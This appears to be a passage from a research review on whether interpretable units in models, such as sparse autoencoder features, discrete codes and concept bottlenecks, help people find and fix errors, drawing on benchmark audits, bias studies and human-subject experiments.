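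*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs in language models. Two of these tests switch off the units most closely linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as an SAE's training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. When Chanin repeated one of the two tests on the same SAE, its scores typically varied by 23% of the average.

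Rankings of very different SAEs were moderately consistent across tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For similar SAEs the correlation was 0.08, so which one ranked highest depended almost entirely on the test. A small lead for one kind of unit on one automatic score, such as the gap between −0.0159 and −0.0188, is therefore weak evidence.

### Do nameable units make better probes?

The most reliable test in Chanin's audit is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested whether SAE units help with a practical task. They trained probes to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The ordinary probes used a language model's embeddings directly, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 units whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

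If SAE units correspond to concepts, a probe that uses them should need fewer examples and be less easily misled. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other probes improves results on new data. For each of 113 questions, they kept the probe that did best on validation data. This was an SAE probe for 14 questions, but adding SAE probes made the average result on new data slightly worse.

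They also found no meaningful average gain from SAE probes with few training examples or with very unequal numbers of yes and no answers. When they deliberately corrupted some training labels, SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones. SAE probes often did worse too when the new texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

Similarly, in the image study, ordinary linear probes on the embeddings matched the bird and object labels much better than the SAE units did, so the units captured only part of the information about those attributes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs, not clusters, and people may still be able to understand the units even though the SAE probes failed. But that failure makes it less plausible that rewriting an embedding in nameable units also makes it easier to use.

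### Grouping, sparsity and discreteness

A code differs from a neuron in several ways, and most comparisons change more than one of them:

| Unit | Combines several neurons | Units on at once | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | No | Many | Graded |
| PCA direction | Yes | All | Graded, can be negative |
| NMF direction | Yes | Some | Graded |
| SAE unit | Yes | Few | Graded |
| Cluster centre as a direction | Yes | All | Graded |
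| Cluster as a code | Yes | One | Fixed |

The CIFAR-10 study compares neurons with cluster centres used as directions. Both are graded, so the clusters' advantage must come from combining neurons, from how k-means chooses the combinations, or from the score itself, not from discreteness. In the human study, people did no better with clusters than with NMF, although the two differ in both sparsity and discreteness. Tamkin and colleagues found discrete codes much more precise than neurons, but they had retrained the network to use the codes.

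Klotz and colleagues come closest to varying only discreteness, because they used the same SAE units with and without their activation strengths. Matching with on-or-off values responded better to edited pictures than a method that used the strengths. This mildly supports treating units as discrete, though the two methods also combined units differently.

None of these studies uses product quantisation, and none names units by their nearest words, the method behind the claim of 2018.

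### The experiment that would compare them fairly

The additive recipe classifier would allow a better comparison, because its matrix V puts any image direction or cluster centre in the same space as the words. An experiment could run as follows:

1. Train the additive classifier once and leave it unchanged.
2. Run k-means on each block of its image embeddings, and NMF or an SAE on the whole embeddings.
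3. Draw random samples of clusters, single image numbers and NMF or SAE directions, and add some random directions as a control.
4. For each unit, list the nearest words and collect pictures from its whole range of values, including weak ones.
5. Ask people to name the units without telling them which kind each one is.
6. Give the names to other people, who use them to predict which new pictures activate the unit.

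Each cluster should be tested in two versions, one where a picture either belongs to the cluster or doesn't, and one where it has a graded value that depends on its distance from the centre. Since the cluster is the same in both, any difference in results would be due to discreteness. Raters could also see only the words or only the pictures, to test which of them the names depend on.

The samples would need to be fairly large. If people could name 60% of the clusters and 45% of the single image numbers, the researchers would need about 170 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

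Of the studies described here, the one by Zhang and colleagues is closest to this design because it has human participants, objective answers and several kinds of unit from the same network. But its participants saw only the five most heavily weighted units of each class, and only pictures that strongly activated the chosen unit. Every method would probably score lower on a random sample of units with weakly activating pictures included.

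## Whether the inspection helps people find and fix errors

Nobody seems to have tested whether the names of the 2018 codes help people spot a misleading cue, predict a mistake or correct the classifier, so the evidence comes from related systems.

### Counting the codes for white and black doctors

The closest case with discrete codes concerns image generators. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied models that compose a picture as a grid of codes and then decode the grid into pixels. Their method, CORTEX, finds the codes that matter most for a concept, such as a kind of animal:

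1. Generate many pictures of each concept and keep their codes.
2. Train a classifier, called the information extractor, to recognise the concept from the codes' vectors.
3. Give each position in a picture an importance score, based on how strongly the extractor's output reacts to small changes in the vector there.
4. Collect the codes at the highest-scoring positions in each picture, and keep those that occur most often.

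The importance of position p for concept y is

$$\max_k \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f_y(E + \epsilon_l)}{\partial E_{k,p}} \right|$$

Here E holds the vectors at all positions, f_y is the extractor's probability for the concept, and k indexes the numbers in the vector at position p. Averaging over N copies with random noise ε makes the score less erratic.

To test the method, Yang and colleagues generated pictures of 1,000 ImageNet categories, each with 256 codes. Their best extractor named the right category 53.07% of the time. They also covered the highest-scoring patches and checked whether ordinary image classifiers could still recognise the category. Covering the top 5 to 50 patches lowered the classifiers' confidence faster than covering the same number of randomly chosen patches.

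Random patches are an easy baseline to beat, because many of them show only background. A harder one uses the 100 most frequent codes in a category's pictures, which anyone can find by counting:

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Drop with CORTEX codes (about 42 patches covered) | Drop with most frequent codes (about 64 patches covered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.6% | 45.4 points | 42.2 points |
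| ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 46.6 points | 41.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 9.5 points | 7.3 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | 36.0 points | 33.2 points |

CORTEX caused larger drops than counting with a third fewer patches, so the extractor helps separate the object from its background. With a weaker extractor, the drops were about the same as for counting, but CORTEX still used fewer patches.

Yang and colleagues also used CORTEX to look for bias in DALL-E mini, which generates pictures from text. They generated 10,000 pictures of "A white doctor in the hospital" and 10,000 of "A black doctor in the hospital", and trained an extractor that told the two apart with 99.95% accuracy. For each group, they kept the ten codes that appeared most often among the 20 highest-scoring positions. They then generated 2,000 pictures with the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital". On average, these contained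 8.55 codes from the white doctors' set and 2.32 from the black doctors' set.

The direction of this result is credible, since Yang and colleagues report that the neutral prompt consistently produces white male doctors. The size of the ratio is harder to interpret. It falls from 3.7 to 2.0 if the sets come from the five highest-scoring positions instead of 20. Some codes in the white doctors' set may also be common in pictures of black doctors, so we can't use the counts to work out what share of the doctors are white. Running the extractor on the 2,000 neutral pictures would measure that share more directly, and a person could also check a sample by eye.

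Yang and colleagues also needed a trained extractor, and 20,000 generated pictures for the doctors alone, to find out which codes went with which group. The 2018 recipe classifier doesn't need an extractor for its labels, because its table of 1,024 codes by 101 dishes gives every code's effect on every dish. For a property that isn't a label, such as a pink box, someone would still have to look at the pictures or train a probe.

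### Finding a cue and removing it

Methods for continuous features have produced more practical results. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrote CLIP's image embeddings as sums of a few words. CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, so the researchers could use the embeddings of 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases as the available directions. For an image embedding z, SpLiCE finds the strengths w that minimise

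$$\lVert C w - z \rVert^2 + 2 \lambda \sum_k w_k, \qquad w_k \geq 0$$

The columns of C are the word embeddings, adjusted to line up pictures with text. This resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), except that every direction has a name from the start. A picture typically gets 5 to 20 words.

Bhalla and colleagues averaged these words over each class of CIFAR100, a collection of small labelled pictures. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the top ten words for the class "woman", while the only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then looked through the 600 pictures in the class "woman" and found at least 70 of women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In ImageNet, "lilac flowers" ranked high for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the butterfly pictures they checked contained purple flowers.

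This is good evidence that a list of named features can help a person find a problem in the data. But the names still need checking, since "doll" was among the top seven words for the class "kimono" even though every picture in that class showed a real person.

SpLiCE also allows edits. Someone can set a word's strength to zero and run a classifier on the result:

| Words removed | Intended effect | Side effect |
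|---|---|---|
| Glasses and eyewear, classifier without extra training | Accuracy at detecting glasses falls from 88% to 69% | Accuracy at gender falls from 97% to 96% |
| Glasses and eyewear, trained linear classifier | Accuracy at detecting glasses falls from 88% to 59% | Accuracy at gender falls from 89% to 85% |
| Forest, bamboo and similar words | Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rises from 48% to 60% | Accuracy on landbirds on land falls from 98% to 97% |

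In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds usually appear against land backgrounds, so classifiers tend to mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. Removing the background words corrected some of these mistakes, but the classifier still got 40% of such pictures wrong. The researchers already knew about the misleading backgrounds, because Waterbirds is a standard test for this problem.

A person could make the same kind of edit to the recipe classifier by setting the row for pink boxes to zero in the table of codes and dishes. Nobody has tested whether this would improve accuracy on cupcakes in pink boxes without reducing it on doughnuts.

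### Fine-tuning through a sparse autoencoder

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used an SAE to control how a model changes during training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet photographs makes it better at similar photographs but often worse at unusual ones, such as sketches. The researchers trained an SAE on the original CLIP and then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

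$$\lambda_1 \lVert \Delta r - D \Delta s \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p} \sum_{k:\, s_k^0 = 0} |s_k|$$

Here Δr is the change in a picture's embedding, Δs is the change in the strengths of its p SAE units, and D turns strengths back into an embedding. The first term penalises changes that the SAE's units can't represent. The second penalises units that are now on but were off in the original model. CLIP can therefore strengthen or weaken the features it already detected in a picture, but adding new ones increases the penalty.

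| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | Average on four sets of unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Penalty on the squared change in the embedding | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalty based on PCA directions | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| Penalty based on the SAE | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Almost all the improvement comes from limiting how far the embeddings move. The SAE adds 0.1 points to the plain squared penalty's score, which is no more than the variation between training runs. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that this gain is marginal. The SAE's advantage was larger on photographs of wild animals, where the original CLIP did badly. Its F1 on the shifted test set was 38.1, against 34.7 for the plain penalty. On FMoW, another dataset, both penalties scored 42.8% on the hardest group of new pictures.

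None of these gains required anyone to know what the units represent. The researchers used the units' names only afterwards, when they looked at individual corrections. For example, the original CLIP had mistaken a pirate ship for a schooner, and its strongest unit for that picture was one associated with schooners. After fine-tuning, the strongest unit was one associated with pirate ships. This change is a plausible explanation for that one correction.

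The result is in line with the 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE probes brought no average improvement over ordinary probes.

### Choosing the concepts in advance

A concept bottleneck model uses a fixed list of concepts that are named in advance, which avoids the problem of naming them later. It estimates how strongly each concept is present, then calculates the label from those estimates alone. If the model misses a bird's striped chest, a user can correct that estimate and see whether the predicted species changes.

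Two models from 2026 apply this idea to text and images. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) classified news articles from an abstract and a photograph, which is close to what the 2018 classifier does. A language model suggested 195 concepts, such as "athletic performance", and other models scored each article for every concept. The smaller version sorted articles into four categories with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck. On 15 bird species, where the differences are finer, accuracy was 79.3% with the bottleneck and 91.3% without it.

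The main problem with such models is leakage, where a concept's unit carries information beyond the concept itself. Early in training, the unit for "athletic performance" had different typical values for articles about technology, music and food, although athletic performance shouldn't help separate those topics. Moreau and colleagues measured leakage with a formula from earlier work. It takes the share of the uncertainty about the label that the model's unit removes, subtracts the share that the concept's reference value removes, and sets any negative result to zero. With four equally common categories, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the model's unit removes 1.2 bits and the reference value removes 0.5, the leakage is (1.2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.35.

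On the news articles, two existing types of bottleneck had average leakages of 0.388 and 0.377. Moreau and colleagues reduced leakage to 0.005 by adding a leakage penalty and a more flexible final layer.

Leakage determines whether a correction works. The researchers replaced each model's concept estimates with the reference values, one concept at a time. Their own model became steadily more accurate. One leakier model got worse because the correction erased information it had been using, and another barely changed. A user who fixed an obvious mistake in a leaky model could therefore make the prediction worse. However, a program made these corrections, and the reference values came from other models' similarity scores rather than human judgement.

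The 2018 codes have no assigned meanings, so information can't leak into them in this sense. The equivalent problem is giving a code the wrong name, such as "doughnuts" for pink boxes. Codes do have one advantage: each is either present or absent, so it can't carry extra information in its exact value as a graded unit can.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the list of concepts is long enough, a linear classifier can reach high accuracy even when the concept units have random weights. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the units' names are right. For this reason, their model estimates concepts for the picture and for the text of each possible label, then picks the label whose concepts match best, instead of using a linear classifier.

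This lowers accuracy somewhat. When trained on the target dataset, the model scored 93.4% on photographs of 101 dishes, compared with 95.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP. The average drop in accuracy over seven datasets was 3.94 points. Without such training, the average drop was 9.84 points, and accuracy on bird species fell from 62.3% to 36.3%.

Shi and colleagues then raised the values of the concepts that their labels marked as present in each test picture. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.74% to 87.06%, as the edit corrected 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong. On birds, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. When they shuffled which concept each label referred to, accuracy dropped to 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on birds, so the gain depended on editing the right concepts.

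A person might not achieve the same gain. To label the training pictures, Shi and colleagues used software that searched each picture only for concepts linked to its correct class. If they labelled the test pictures the same way, those labels partly revealed the correct class.

Concept scores taken directly from CLIP have a more basic weakness. They evidently depend much more on the class of the picture than on whether a part is visible, so a user can't rely on them to check whether the part is there. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) compared pictures of the same class in which a part, such as a bird's tail, was or wasn't visible. For birds, the average score for the part was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it wasn't. Pictures of a different class without the part scored 12.73. Across three datasets,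 the pictures without the part had the higher score in 40–50% of comparisons.

### What people do with the explanations

In most of these tests, researchers or programs found the cues and made the edits. Two studies, one by Bhalla and colleagues and one by Shi and colleagues, asked people to rate explanations, and people in both preferred the researchers' own method. But Bhalla and colleagues used only pictures that the model had classified correctly, and Shi and colleagues showed each picture with its correct label, so neither study tested whether the explanations help people notice mistakes.

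*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) measured people's decisions in two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model had misclassified two of the ten. One group had no help, a second saw the model's label, and a third also saw which of six concepts, such as "time pressure", the model had detected. A fourth group could change the concepts and watch the label update.

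| Help from the model | Accuracy, all emails | Accuracy, emails the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – |
| Label only | 81% | 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 68% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | – |

All three kinds of help were better than none, but the differences between them were far from significant. Most of the benefit came from seeing the label, which doesn't require interpretability.

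More encouragingly, the last column shows that when the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right more often than those who saw only the label (p = 0.047). The overall figures imply that both groups were about 87% or 88% accurate on the emails the model got right, so the concepts seem to have helped people reject bad advice without making them distrust good advice. However, the p-value is only just below the usual threshold, and each participant saw only two emails that the model got wrong.

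In the other experiment, people told two species of sparrow apart using visible features such as a striped chest. From both experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts improve accuracy only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people change them. The evidence for the last condition is weaker because part of the analysis leaves out participants who never interacted with the concepts, and the participants who did may have been more careful.

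*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) found no significant gain in accuracy. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten pictures of skin conditions, with help from a model that classified about 70% of them correctly. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often, but their trust was sometimes misplaced.

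Many participants who could change concepts never did. Seven of the 12 doctors and 23 of the 52 blackjack players changed at least one. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243 altered the model's label. The samples were small, especially for the doctors, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit.

People may also overlook what a correct explanation implies. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants saw concept explanations suggesting that a model had or had not used the background of a scene. Which kind they saw made no apparent difference to how they judged the model. If that holds more widely, a user could see "pink boxes" in an explanation and still not realise that the classifier will fail on cupcakes in a pink box.

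*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified architectural styles with a model's help. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate, both with the model's help and when they worked alone afterwards. The explanations were deliberately misleading, so an occasional wrong name for a code may do less harm.

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured how often explanations misled people inspecting products. In the study, 32 people looked at product pictures and judged whether the model's verdict was correct and whether its explanation helped. An explanation counted as misleading if a person found it helpful but misjudged whether the verdict was correct, a case that a survey of helpfulness alone would count as a success. This happened in 3.1% of cases with the concept bottleneck, the lowest rate among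 the methods compared.

The results are better when people repair a model than when they judge its individual answers. Furby and colleagues describe earlier work in which participants chose concepts to remove from a classifier after the data had changed. Removing those concepts improved accuracy more than removing random ones, and almost as much as retraining the model. In a similar task in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people look at the ten image patches that best match each learned feature and mark the features that don't focus on the object in question. This task would also suit discrete image codes.

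### Tagging, moderation and medical decisions

Repairing a whole model is also the most realistic use for the 2018 codes. A photo website that tags millions of pictures can't have people check every prediction, and most mistakes do little harm. But an engineer could take a tag that often goes wrong, list the 20 codes that raise its score the most, and look through the pictures for each code, which would take 20 minutes at a minute per code. Changing one code's contribution would then affect every picture with that code. If the website already uses codes for speed, it wouldn't need another model for the inspection.

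Without codes, the engineer could cluster the continuous embeddings or apply SpLiCE to the wrongly tagged pictures. Both would probably reveal many of the same cues, and SpLiCE would also provide possible names for them. The advantage of codes is that the engineer could calculate how a change would affect every score before making it.

Moderators of hateful memes have a harder task, because the meaning often depends on the combination of text and picture. A caption may be a compliment over one picture and an insult over another. The 2018 classifier adds a fixed contribution for each word and each code, so it can't represent how the picture changes the caption's meaning. Inspecting its codes would show exactly how it reached a score, but no change to their contributions would remove this limitation.

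Hee and Lee (2025), in *Demystifying Hateful Content*, had a multimodal language model write a short interpretation of each meme, then gave their classifier both the meme and the interpretation. On Facebook's collection of hateful memes, the classifier ranked a random hateful meme above a random harmless one 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% without the interpretation. Three students rated how much the interpretations of 150 memes helped in identifying hateful content, and the average rating was 3.15 out of 5.

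All 150 memes were hateful, so the ratings don't show whether the interpretations would help a moderator clear a harmless meme. The study also didn't test whether the students made better moderation decisions with the interpretations than without them. Some interpretations were wrong, including one that described a meme that insulted people with rainbow flags as being about mental illness in the community. The classifier receives the meme as well as the interpretation, so it can reach the right answer for reasons that aren't in the interpretation.

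Doctors have to judge one case at a time, and named concepts have a clear advantage over codes here because a doctor can look for them in the picture. Dermatologists chose the terms in the skin study, such as "plaque" and "scale". A code from k-means has no agreed definition to check. Even with familiar terms, the doctors showed no significant gain in accuracy. Before relying on either kind of explanation, a hospital would need to compare doctors who see it with doctors who see only the predicted label, using cases that include enough of the model's mistakes.
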